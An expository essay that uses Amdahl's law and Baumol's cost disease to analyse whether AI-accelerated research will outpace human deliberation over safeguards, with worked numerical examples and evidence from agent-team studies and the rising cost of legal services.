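# Amdahl's Law, Baumol's Cost Disease and the Gap Between AI-Accelerated Research and Human Deliberation

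## The claim that AI speeds research but not deliberation

Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease are two models from the 1960s of what happens when one part of a process gets faster and another part does not. Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, a job can never take less time than the steps that nobody has sped up. Baumol's cost disease comes from economics. When productivity rises in some industries but not in others, work in the others grows steadily more expensive by comparison.

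Artificial intelligence (AI) may produce the same pattern by making research many times faster while legislatures, courts and treaty conferences keep working at about their present pace. If the faster research yields dangerous technologies, people will have to agree on laws or defences against them before putting these in place. The time needed to reach agreement might then determine how long it takes to make a new technology safe.

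A hazard here is a newly available way to cause large-scale harm that comes from a technology other than AI, such as an engineered pathogen or a new weapon. A safeguard is a law, rule or technical defence that brings a hazard under control. Deliberation is the consulting, arguing, bargaining and deciding by which people reach a binding collective decision. It includes a committee taking evidence on a bill or two governments negotiating over inspections, but not a scientist thinking alone about a proof.

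### Asymmetric acceleration

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the fullest version of the claim. It asks readers to imagine that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had instead arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. If political events speed up as well, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent states write their constitutions within a year.

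Their most telling example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, the thirteen-day standoff in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to settle on a response to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of it. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a quite different and much riskier course. This is one participant's judgement in hindsight, but it isolates the effect of time by keeping the people and the facts the same. It also suggests that a government can decide in time but decide badly, a failure that a measure of delay would miss.

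If everything sped up by the same factor, history would run the same course, only sooner, because the negotiators would also think ten times faster. The difficulty arises when some processes speed up and others do not, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. In their words, "accelerating technological progress is like slowing the processes which don't accelerate along with it." In their second thought experiment, technology therefore advances from 1925 to 2025 exactly as it did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. People then have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it, just as they would if a century of inventions arrived in a decade.

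Speeding up research is equivalent to slowing down deliberation only in the ratio between their speeds. Suppose a treaty takes five years to negotiate. If research becomes ten times faster, fifty years' worth of new technology, measured at the old pace, appears during the talks instead of five. The ratio would be the same if research had kept its old pace and the talks had taken fifty years, but then everyone would have waited forty-five years longer for the treaty.

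### Why research might race ahead

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The amount of research-relevant thinking that AI systems can do depends on the number of chips, how efficiently the software uses them and how capable each model is. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that this amount was growing at least 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would begin to grow at roughly the AI rate.

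In their model, progress grows less than proportionally with research effort because discoveries get harder to make as a field matures and each extra researcher working in parallel adds less. With both effects included, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, nearly doubling every year. In their cautious scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, effort grows fivefold a year.

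This calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which their scenarios still exceed by a wide margin. But raising the requirement does not properly account for a step that thinking cannot shorten. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave the example of an ideal trial of how diet in early life affects life expectancy, which would take seventy years. He called such bottlenecks, together with regulatory ones such as drug approval, the most important difference between the thought experiment and what is likely to happen. He and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while particle physics and drug development moved slowly, and the decade could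 still produce a century's worth of advances. That answer is sound for the total, but it also means that the speedup would differ greatly from one technology to the next, so a tenfold average is of little use for predicting when any particular hazard would arrive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons why deliberation would stay slow, but no measurements. Human brains do not get faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules, such as terms of office that last years. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even AI far abler than any person would necessarily shorten the process dramatically. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill said this would add working time, but probably not nearly as much as the situation would require.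 He and Wiblin both thought that even getting agreement to try it would probably take too long. MacAskill expects private companies to hand work over to AI well before governments do, because governments have stricter rules on data privacy and procurement.

None of this shows that deliberation cannot speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help decision-makers significantly. Their claim requires only that research move much faster than deliberation.

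### The older idea that law trails technology

The complaint long predates AI. In the early 1920s the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions and the change in customs and laws that should follow. He estimated that the United States took up forest conservation at least 25 years late. Legal scholars now call the delay the pacing problem, a term that appears in the subtitle of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's essay collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Gary Marchant's chapter adds that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades, which would widen the gap further. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives a recent example. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not define general-purpose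 AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and negotiators were still disagreeing about how to cover the most advanced of these systems in the last weeks of talks in 2023. The closest thing to a current official statement is in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which states that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Governments initiated that series of reports, and more than thirty countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, but the text does not necessarily represent any government's view.

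Emborg and Bengio et al. discuss AI as the thing to regulate. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the broader claim that AI speeds up the arrival of everything else that might need regulating, which they write would intensify the pacing problem tenfold. They carry that number over from their tenfold speedup of research, and it would be right only if hazards grew as fast as research and deliberation did not speed up at all.

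Ogburn also saw how hard such delays are to measure. When a law first became necessary is often a matter of opinion, and a proposed reform does not prove that the existing law is out of date. A measure of delay therefore needs a clear start and end. Here the lag is the calendar time from the arrival of a hazard to a working safeguard against it, since a statute on paper may control nothing. If a new weapon becomes available in 2030, a ban passes in 2033 and inspectors can enforce it only from 2036, the lag is six years. In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 29 policymakers, researchers and other specialists about the future of European AI rules (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). The panel broadly agreed that whether the rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their original scope or technical detail. The panel was small and had few members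 from industry, but the point holds for other technologies too.

The backlog is the number of hazards that have arrived but don't yet have a working safeguard. Lag and backlog can change separately. If every safeguard still takes six years but hazards arrive twice as often, the lag stays at six years and the backlog doubles. Together they measure the hazard–governance gap, the extent to which hazards run ahead of safeguards. Speedup is the old elapsed time for a piece of work divided by the new elapsed time. A laboratory that used to need twenty months to design a vaccine and now needs two has a speedup of ten.

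### The argument in numbered form

With these terms the claim becomes a short argument.

1. AI greatly speeds up research.
2. Faster research brings hazards faster.
3. Safeguards depend on deliberation, which AI speeds up much less than research.

Conclusion: deliberation comes to dominate the time it takes to reach a safeguard, and the gap between hazards and safeguards widens.

Someone might accept that AI will transform mathematics and software but doubt premise 2, arguing that dangerous technologies depend more on materials, factories and skilled workers than on ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse support premise 2 with a varied list of possible hazards. Engineered pathogens fit the premise best, because a burst of research would make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Swarms of insect-sized armed drones would build on existing components. Atomically precise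 manufacturing, the assembly of objects molecule by molecule, has largely yet to be developed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in the acceleration. Vastly larger nuclear arsenals, also on the list, would be a grave danger, but they would result mainly from industrial growth and would not require any new discovery.

Research also produces defences, which complicates premise 3. For pathogens, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention germ-killing ultraviolet light for indoor spaces, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for spotting new diseases early. AI could speed up the design of all of these, but whether they would reach schools and hospitals sooner depends on who has to approve and pay for them. A company can fit lamps in its own offices if a manager orders it, while a national stockpile needs a budget approved by a legislature. The strength of premise 3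 therefore varies by safeguard, and it is strongest for treaties, where every party must consent.

Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease link the claim's premises to its conclusion. Suppose that a safeguard requires research followed by deliberation, and that only the research gets faster. Amdahl's law then gives deliberation's share of the remaining time and the minimum total time, however fast the research becomes. Baumol's model describes the corresponding effect on cost. Neither model is evidence that AI speeds up research, that hazards follow from it, or that parliaments will stay slow, which are all empirical questions. The backlog also depends on how many safeguards are in progress at once, as well as how long each takes. A legislature that takes six years over every safeguard can keep the backlog steady if it works on enough of them in parallel to finish as many each year as there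 are new hazards.

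## Amdahl's law and the limit set by an unaccelerated step

Gene Amdahl, the architect of IBM's System/360 computers, set out the reasoning behind the law at a conference in 1967. He was arguing against computer designers who had said for a decade that single processors were near their limits and that faster machines would need many processors working together. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40 per cent of the instructions executed in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, meaning that each step had to wait for the one before, so extra processors could not share the work. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping, but Amdahl thought a cut to one third highly improbable. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a machine with many processors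 to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing, and that effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

His paper contains no equations. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015), the formula was on the slides he showed that year in a debate with Daniel Slotnick about the ILLIAC IV, a machine with 64 processors. Amdahl expected its operating system to take up 25 to 45 per cent of the processors' time, which would leave the machine only two to four times as fast as a single processor. Three years later Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation repeated the formula in a report and called it Amdahl's law. Amdahl came to support computers with many independent processors, and he said he had never meant his argument to apply to them. The formula has outlasted the forecast because it is simple arithmetic about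 time and holds for any job with a fast part and a slow part.

### Adding up the times

Suppose a job takes time T. AI makes a share p of that time s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The accelerated part now takes pT/s, and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. The speedup is the old total divided by the new one, so T cancels out:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the unaccelerated share, the fraction of the original elapsed time that AI does not shorten. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling:

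ceiling = 1 / (1 − p)

Amdahl's estimate roughly fits this formula. Halving the housekeeping would reduce it to 20 per cent, for a ceiling of 5, and cutting it to a third would reduce it to about 13 per cent, for a ceiling of 7.5.

A hypothetical safeguard needs six years of research and then four years of deliberation. If AI accelerates only the research, 40 per cent of the original time is unaccelerated, so the whole process can become at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times faster.

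| Research speedup | Research (years) | Deliberation (years) | Total (years) | Overall speedup | Deliberation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.43 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.17 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 | 2.46 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 100% |

When research becomes ten times faster, deliberation's share of the total time more than doubles, but only because research takes less time. Deliberation takes four years in every row. The safeguard arrives 5.4 years sooner than it would have without AI. People who say that deliberation has "become the bottleneck" are right about where to look for the next improvement, but they would be wrong to conclude that the whole process has slowed down.

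Cutting deliberation by a quarter saves a full year, while going from tenfold to hundredfold faster research saves only about half a year. If AI also halved the time for deliberation, the total at tenfold research speed would be 2.6 years and the maximum overall speedup would double to fivefold. The limit therefore depends on the assumption that deliberation stays slow.

Amdahl's law therefore supports the numbered argument's claim that deliberation comes to dominate, but not its claim that the gap widens. If work on the safeguard starts when the hazard arrives, the lag in this example falls from ten years to 4.6. The gap can widen only if something else changes too, such as hazards arriving more often.

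### Steps that overlap

The formula adds the two times together, which assumes that deliberation starts only after the research is complete. It also assumes that the amount of work stays the same and that faster research doesn't change how long deliberation takes. Real safeguards can violate all three assumptions.

When steps overlap, as when a legislature holds hearings while scientists are still working, the sum of their lengths overstates the total time, so planners use the critical path instead. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) described this method, which grew out of work on engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. A job can start only when every job it depends on has finished, so its earliest start is the latest of those finishing times. Repeating this calculation from the first job to the last gives the earliest date on which the project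 can finish. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent jobs, and a delay to any job on it delays the whole project. Kelley and Walker called the other jobs floaters, because they have time to spare. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, defines the critical path the same way in its scheduling guide, *Ten Best Practices*.

Suppose that in the six-plus-four-year example, deliberation can begin once a third of the research is done. At the old pace, deliberation starts after two years and ends after six, when the research also finishes, so both steps take six years in total instead of ten. With research ten times faster, deliberation starts after 0.2 years and ends after 4.2. The speedup is 6/4.2, or 1.43, and it cannot exceed 1.5 however fast research becomes. Overlapping the steps makes the safeguard arrive sooner at either research pace, but it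 reduces the gain from faster research because much of the research no longer delays the safeguard.

If the two steps could start together, speeding up research would stop helping even earlier. The total would fall from six years to four once research was 1.5 times faster, and further speedup would not reduce it. A paper from the Project Management Institute, *Linear programming*, gives the general rule that shortening a job off the critical path does not shorten the project, and shortening one on it can make a different path critical.

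GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes a real case of overlap, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. Companies started large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still under way, and they combined trial phases or ran them at the same time. A company that manufactures early risks making millions of doses of a vaccine that then fails its trial. Legislators who start early run a similar risk, because they may agree on rules for a filter or a vaccine that researchers later reject, and then have to negotiate again.

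### A workload that grows

The best-known objection to Amdahl's law concerns its assumption that the amount of work is fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from Sandia National Laboratories, where a machine with 1,024 processors ran three engineering simulations. Serial work, which cannot be split among processors, took up 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the time. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021.

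His explanation was that people with a larger machine rarely run the same problem on it. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the machine, while loading the program and other serial work stay about the same. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and asked how long one processor would have needed for the larger problem. If u is the unaccelerated share of the new elapsed time and N is the speedup of the rest, then

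scaled speedup = u + (1 − u) × N

Suppose a legislature takes four years to approve and fund a vaccine programme, and a research team needs six years to develop each vaccine, so the programme has one vaccine after ten years. If the team works ten times faster, it can develop ten vaccines in the six years after the vote, work that would have taken sixty years at the old pace. The scaled speedup is 0.4 + 0.6 × 10, or 6.4, because the programme has done 64 years' worth of work in ten. The first vaccine still arrives after 4.6 years, as in Amdahl's calculation, and the tenth arrives in year ten.

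The gain depends on one vote covering all ten vaccines. If each vaccine needed its own four-year debate, and the legislature took them one at a time, ten vaccines would take 46 years instead of 100, and the speedup would be back at 2.17. So Gustafson's reply applies to safeguards only where a single decision can authorise a lot of research, as a general power to fund vaccines might. It helps much less with treaties that countries negotiate weapon by weapon.

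Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two formulas are the same law. Amdahl's uses the unaccelerated share of the time before the speedup, and Gustafson's uses the share after it. In the vaccine example, deliberation takes four of the ten years after the speedup, or 40 per cent. The same ten vaccines would have taken 64 years at the old pace, and four years is 6.25 per cent of that. Amdahl's formula with 6.25 per cent gives a speedup of 6.4, as Gustafson's does with 40 per cent. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, generalises the conversion by writing Gustafson's law as Amdahl's law with an accelerated share that rises as the system grows.

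Confusing deliberation's share of the time before the speedup with its share afterwards produces large errors. An analyst who studied the original example after AI had arrived would find that deliberation takes 87 per cent of the time. If the analyst put 87 per cent into Amdahl's formula, a tenfold research speedup would appear to have made the process only 1.13 times faster. The true figure is 2.17, because the formula requires the share from before the speedup, which was 40 per cent. Shi recommends working with the times instead of percentages.

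### Latency and throughput

The vaccine programme finished ten times as many vaccines in ten years, but its first vaccine did not arrive ten times sooner. Latency is how long one item takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many items are finished per year. Engineers have long found throughput easier to improve than latency. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared computer parts from the early 1980s with those of about twenty years later. Bandwidth, the throughput of data, was about 140 times higher for a disk from 2003 than for one from 1983, but the wait before the data began to arrive was only about eight times shorter.

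Patterson writes that lower latency helps bandwidth, "but not vice versa", and disks show why. Spinning a disk faster shortens the wait for the right spot to come round and delivers more data per second. Packing the data more densely also delivers more per second but leaves the wait unchanged.

The same holds for committees. Suppose one committee takes four years over each safeguard and handles one at a time. Four such committees working in parallel finish one safeguard a year on average. The extra committees can reduce the time a safeguard waits for deliberation to begin, but the deliberation still takes four years. If the single committee instead learned to finish in two years, each safeguard would take half as long and the committee would complete twice as many.

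Four committees could divide one safeguard among themselves if its parts were separate enough, for example if one committee dealt with laboratory licensing and another with compensation for farmers. Someone would then have to reconcile the drafts, and the final vote would have to wait for the slowest committee. This is Amdahl's original problem with people in place of processors, and reconciliation and voting are the unaccelerated part.

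### The law applied to work with AI agents

Several papers from 2026 apply Amdahl's law to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents working on coding projects. Each project had twenty subtasks, which the researchers assigned to agents in advance. In the highly parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain, each depending on the one before, and in the highly serial version, sixteen depended on one another. As the law predicts, more parallel projects gained more from extra agents, and the highly serial ones gained almost nothing. Even the highly parallel projects reached a speedup of only about 2.2, significantly below the limit from Amdahl's formula, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6,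 one of the three models tested, did not fall significantly short of it. The law gives an upper limit because it leaves out the time that coordination takes. The experiment supports the law for divided work in general, but it included no people, so it did not measure how much human deliberation slows a project.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, considers chip design, where an AI system may write a circuit description quickly but engineers must still establish that the circuit works. If writing takes 20 per cent of the time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the process would be only 1.25 times faster. Wang uses the 20 per cent figure as an illustration and does not claim that it holds in real projects. In a second hypothetical case, a design change takes 100 units of time: 20 for writing, 10 for coordination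 and review, and 70 for checking. Making the writing 20 times faster reduces the total to 81. If the engineers can also reuse three quarters of their earlier checks, with record-keeping adding 4 units, the total falls to 32.5. Most of the saving comes from less checking. Wang also warns that a fast generator can produce more candidates than reviewers can handle, which slows the review.

That would break the third assumption, that faster research leaves the time for the other steps unchanged. The mathematics paper *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) gives an example. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to construct a counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a machine-learning method. The result was correct, but the argument was so long and intricate that reviewing it was extremely tedious. Asking the models to criticise their own work caught some errors but missed others. The researchers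 found that AI had mostly moved human effort from generating arguments to verifying them. If faster research added a year of scrutiny to the deliberation in the six-plus-four-year example, the total would rise from 4.6 years to 5.6, and the speedup would fall from 2.17 to 1.79.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this human effort in general terms. It treats a task as a long series of decisions. Some are routine, so an AI agent can predict what the person wants. For the others, which Liang calls novel, the person has to tell the agent. The novel fraction is the unaccelerated share. If 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and the remaining 10 per cent is a chain of insights that must come one after another, the speedup can be at most tenfold. Liang notes that this is consistent with the forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century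 of biological progress into five to ten years. But the 90 per cent is an assumption, so the agreement lends the forecast little support. The model also leaves out physical waits such as clinical trials, which would add to the total time.

In Liang's model, a team can finish sooner than one person by dividing the work, but the total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. Team members also have to coordinate, and they have more output to combine when each of them commands faster agents. For a task of 5,000 decisions, with costs that Liang chose, the best team without AI has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has 18 people and finishes in 55 units, a speedup of only 1.8. A company could shrink its teams this way, but a parliament could not easily do so because its members represent different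 voters.

Liang suggests that the bottleneck would ease if software could check the results, as it can for a computer program with good tests or a formal mathematical proof, because people would then need to inspect much less. It would also ease if an agent learned during a task, since it would need fewer instructions as it went along. In the model in *Leverage Laws* (2026), the time people spend reviewing work and answering an agent's questions can shrink to almost nothing as the system matures. Planning time also shrinks but never reaches zero, because every task contains some information that the system could not have had in advance.

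Both models start from a person who has a goal and must convey it to a machine. Liang states this as an assumption and adds that people who work out what they want along the way have to stay involved throughout. Deliberation is largely this kind of work. Two governments negotiating over weapons inspections have no shared goal to give an agent until they have agreed on one, and no software test can replace their consent. An agent could still shorten parts of deliberation by drafting the text, finding precedents and proposing compromises.

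## Baumol's cost disease and the rising price of slow work

In the 1960s the Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why costs kept rising in theatres and orchestras. Their best-known example, which New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes, is a 45-minute quartet by Schubert. Performing it takes four musicians a total of three hours of labour, and nobody has found a way to do it with much less. Meanwhile, output per working hour in the whole economy had grown by roughly 2 per cent a year over the previous half-century, according to their book, *Performing Arts* (1966).

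A violinist could take a job in another industry, so orchestras have to raise pay roughly in step with other employers. If wages and factory productivity both grow by 2 per cent a year, they double in about 35 years. A factory worker then earns twice as much and produces twice as much, so the labour cost of each product stays the same. The quartet needs as much labour as before, so its labour cost doubles. The concert costs more because factories have become more productive, not because the musicians play worse or the orchestra wastes money.

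### The two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended this reasoning to a whole economy with two sectors. Labour productivity grows steadily in one and stays fixed in the other. Here research takes the place of the growing sector and deliberation that of the fixed one. An hour of deliberation always yields a units of output. An hour of research yields b units at the start and g times as much later on, where g keeps growing. Both sectors pay the same hourly wage W, and labour is the only cost. A unit of deliberation therefore costs W/a and a unit of research costs W/(b × g). Dividing the first by the second gives

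relative cost of deliberation = (b/a) × g

The wage cancels out, so the result holds however fast pay rises. When research productivity rises tenfold, so does the price of a unit of deliberation relative to a unit of research, and this ratio rises without limit as long as research productivity keeps growing.

The only assumption Baumol thought essential was that the nature of an activity largely determines whether its productivity can keep growing. People buying an air conditioner do not care how many hours of labour went into it, but parents care how much time a teacher has for each child and would not accept a class of fifty as a gain in productivity. Deliberation resembles teaching in this respect. A committee that spends an hour on each bill instead of a day gets through more bills but deliberates less on each one. Baumol placed much of city government in the slow sector, including the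 police and inspection services.

Baumol also warned that the division is a matter of degree. Jet travel makes a professor who lectures across the country more productive, and a recording lets one performance reach millions of listeners. The closest equivalent of a recording in lawmaking may be a general statute. If one law covers a whole class of pathogens, the hours legislators spend on it achieve more than if they had debated a single microbe.

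The common wage is also a simplification. Legislatures can set their members' pay without regard to the market, though they compete with private employers for lawyers and scientific advisers. The assumption that people continue to work in both sectors is a more serious limitation. If AI systems did all the research, progress in research would not necessarily raise anyone's wages, and moving people into deliberation would not slow research down. Deliberation would still become more expensive relative to research, because research would be getting cheaper, but the model's predictions about how labour divides between the two would no longer apply.

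Baumol's model does not measure how long a piece of work takes. The quartet lasts 45 minutes whatever the musicians earn. If four years of deliberation occupy five hundred people instead of fifty, the cost in Baumol's model is ten times as high, but the result under Amdahl's law is the same because only elapsed time counts. A rising cost of deliberation is therefore not evidence that safeguards are taking longer to arrive.

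### More deliberation, or less for each result

Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 workers do research and the other five deliberate, and that research productivity then rises tenfold. The result depends on how much deliberation people still want at the higher price, and Baumol worked out two cases.

In one, society insists on as much deliberation for each research result as before, perhaps because the law requires a review of every new product. The results that used to occupy 95 researchers now need only 9.5, while the deliberation that goes with them still needs five people. Deliberation's share of the labour rises to 5/14.5, or about 34 per cent. The whole workforce of 100 can produce 100/14.5 times as much as before, so research and deliberation both grow 6.9-fold. (Amdahl's formula gives the same figure for an unaccelerated share of 5 per cent, with labour in place of time.)

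In the other case, the shares of its money that society spends on research and deliberation don't change. Since the wage is the same everywhere, the labour shares stay at 95 and 5 per cent. Research output rises tenfold while the amount of deliberation stays the same, so each result gets a tenth as much deliberation.

| | Deliberation's share of labour | Research output | Deliberation output | Deliberation per result |
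|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speedup | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same deliberation per result | 34% | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1 |
| Same spending shares | 5% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The model therefore predicts far more spending on deliberation, far less deliberation per innovation, or a mix of the two. The trade-off worsens as research becomes more productive. With a hundredfold increase in research productivity, deliberation would need 84 per cent of all labour to keep the old ratio, and total output would be only 16.8 times its original level. Output could never exceed 20 times that level while the ratio stayed fixed. Baumol proved that, with a fixed ratio and a fixed workforce, the economy's growth rate equals the growth rate of productivity in the fast sector multiplied by that sector's share of labour, so growth falls towards zero as labour moves into the slow sector.

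Baumol expected people to keep paying for some services as their prices rose and to give up others. Families kept paying for higher education because good jobs increasingly required a degree, and colleges absorbed a growing share of income. Large stately houses, which need many servants, had almost disappeared. Deliberation includes both kinds of service. An agency that must by law hold a hearing before it licenses a product will hold it and ask for a bigger budget. A parliamentary inquiry into a technology that nobody has yet misused is optional and would be easier to drop.

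Few research results are dangerous, so a society could let deliberation per result fall a long way without neglecting any hazards. But if hazards multiply as fast as results do, constant spending shares would leave the same number of deliberators facing ten times as many hazards. The backlog would grow unless they had been idle before or one decision could cover many hazards. If the ratio of deliberation to results stayed constant instead, the amount of deliberation would keep pace, although each safeguard could still take as long as before.

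### Evidence from American industries

The economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions in 2008 on data for American industries from 1948 to 2001. He compared industries whose productivity grew at different rates and found that the stagnant ones had rising relative prices and falling relative output. This differs from the first of Baumol's cases, in which buyers hold the ratio of outputs constant. Nordhaus also found that the growing weight of stagnant industries had slowed overall productivity growth.

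Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, measured this drag again with data on 63 industries from 1949 to 2019. The data adjust for workers' skills, so an hour of highly paid work counts as more labour than an hour of low-paid work. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, grew by 0.57 per cent a year. It would have grown by 0.81 per cent a year if every industry had kept the share of the economy it had around 1950. Over seventy years, that difference of 0.24 percentage points would have made productivity 18 per cent higher. The drag on labour productivity was 0.16 percentage points a year.

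The drag was worst in the 1980s, at 0.48 points, and had fallen to 0.13 in the last decade of the data. Duernecker and colleagues expect it to stay lower than in the past. Most of the earlier drag came from work moving out of goods production, which is now only about a fifth of the economy. Their model, fitted to American data, also implies that households switch from stagnant services to more productive ones as the price gap widens. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expected the effect to fade quickly in the United States, but not in Europe, where some service industries with stagnant productivity have grown greatly.

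Their reason for optimism applies less well to deliberation. A household that finds the theatre too expensive can watch a film, but a government that needs other countries to accept inspections has no such substitute. The historical record is also a weak guide to the size of the effect. Productivity growth in most of these industries differed by a few percentage points a year, whereas a tenfold rise over a decade is about 26 per cent a year. The studies support Baumol's account of which way prices move, but they don't show how much people would cut back on deliberation if its relative cost rose that quickly.

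### Lawyers' fees and vanishing trials

Official statistics do not measure the productivity of deliberation. Legal services are a partial stand-in, since lawyers argue and courts reach binding decisions. Abramowicz's *Law's Cost Disease* examines whether American law has stagnated in Baumol's sense and how AI might affect it.

Prices suggest that it has. Between 2001 and 2023, the price of legal services to consumers rose 22 per cent relative to consumer prices in general. A separate index of what law firms charge rose 45 per cent relative to consumer prices between 1997, when the index began, and 2021. These indices cannot show whether the work improved. Statisticians can adjust the price of a suitcase when leather trim replaces vinyl, but they have no comparable way to adjust a lawyer's fee, and in a lawsuit one side's success is the other side's failure. Caseloads provide weaker evidence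 for the same conclusion. The number of American lawyers grew by 30 per cent between 2000 and 2022, but there is no sign that the number of cases people brought rose to match.

Abramowicz's strongest evidence is the decline of trials. Trials accounted for 12 per cent of the civil cases that federal courts disposed of in 1962, but only about 1 per cent by 2017. Criminal trials have also declined, as have trials in England, Ontario and most American states with data.

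Higher costs could produce this decline by making settlement more attractive. Suppose a claimant expects to win $100,000 at trial, while the defendant expects to lose only $70,000. If a trial costs each side $10,000, the claimant expects to keep $90,000 and the defendant expects to pay $80,000 in all, so no settlement suits them both. If the cost doubles to $20,000 each, the claimant expects to keep $80,000 and the defendant expects to pay $90,000. Any settlement between those sums now leaves both better off than a trial would, even though they disagree about the case as much as before.

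The legal historian John Langbein instead attributes the decline in trials to changes in procedure. Federal rules that took effect in 1938 gave each side much more access to the other's evidence, and parties who have seen the same evidence disagree less about what a court will do. Later rules encouraged judges to promote settlement. Marc Galanter, who has studied the decline for decades, asks why the effect of those rules should still be growing nearly eighty years later, and why car accident cases remain the most likely to reach trial although both sides usually share their information. Abramowicz tries to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that rising costs also led courts to adopt procedures that avoid trials. That would explain why the decline has been gradual, but he acknowledges that he has no evidence of cause and effect.

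Abramowicz also gives three reasons to doubt that law has stagnated. Word processors, searchable databases and software for sorting evidence all save labour, although each brought most of its gain when it arrived and improved slowly afterwards. Courts publish more decisions every year, which may help lawyers to settle questions without litigation, unless new complications appear faster than judges can resolve them. Settlements also resolve disputes, often at much lower cost than trials, and their spread would be a gain in productivity if they reached the same results. But a settlement may depend more on one party's greater wealth than on the merits of the case. Abramowicz suspects that law has still fallen behind the most productive industries.

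The decline of trials looks like Baumol's second case, in which people respond to a rising price by using less of a service. The parallel with lawmaking is incomplete, because two parties to a lawsuit can settle privately without affecting anyone else, while skipping a legislative debate on a new pathogen leaves the danger to the public unaddressed. Legislators can still use cheaper procedures, as some courts have. Abramowicz describes an experimental housing court that relies on non-lawyer inspectors and a judge who questions the parties directly. A legislature could similarly hand technical decisions to an agency, though it would have less direct control over them.

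### If AI makes law more productive

Abramowicz expects AI eventually to make law one of the productive sectors, though perhaps not within a decade. Much of the sceptical case he sets out is now dated because it concerns models no later than GPT-4, which invented precedents and could not process a long case file. Other objections do not depend on the quality of the model. Lawyers might use professional rules to restrict a technology that threatens their income, and society might insist that a human decide each case.

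Even a large improvement in deliberation might not be enough, because Baumol's model depends on relative productivity. Suppose AI doubles the output of each hour of deliberation while making research ten times more productive. The cost of deliberation relative to research would still rise fivefold. Keeping the old amount of deliberation per result would require 21 per cent of labour, compared with 34 per cent if deliberation had not improved. With constant spending shares, each result would get a fifth of the old deliberation instead of a tenth.

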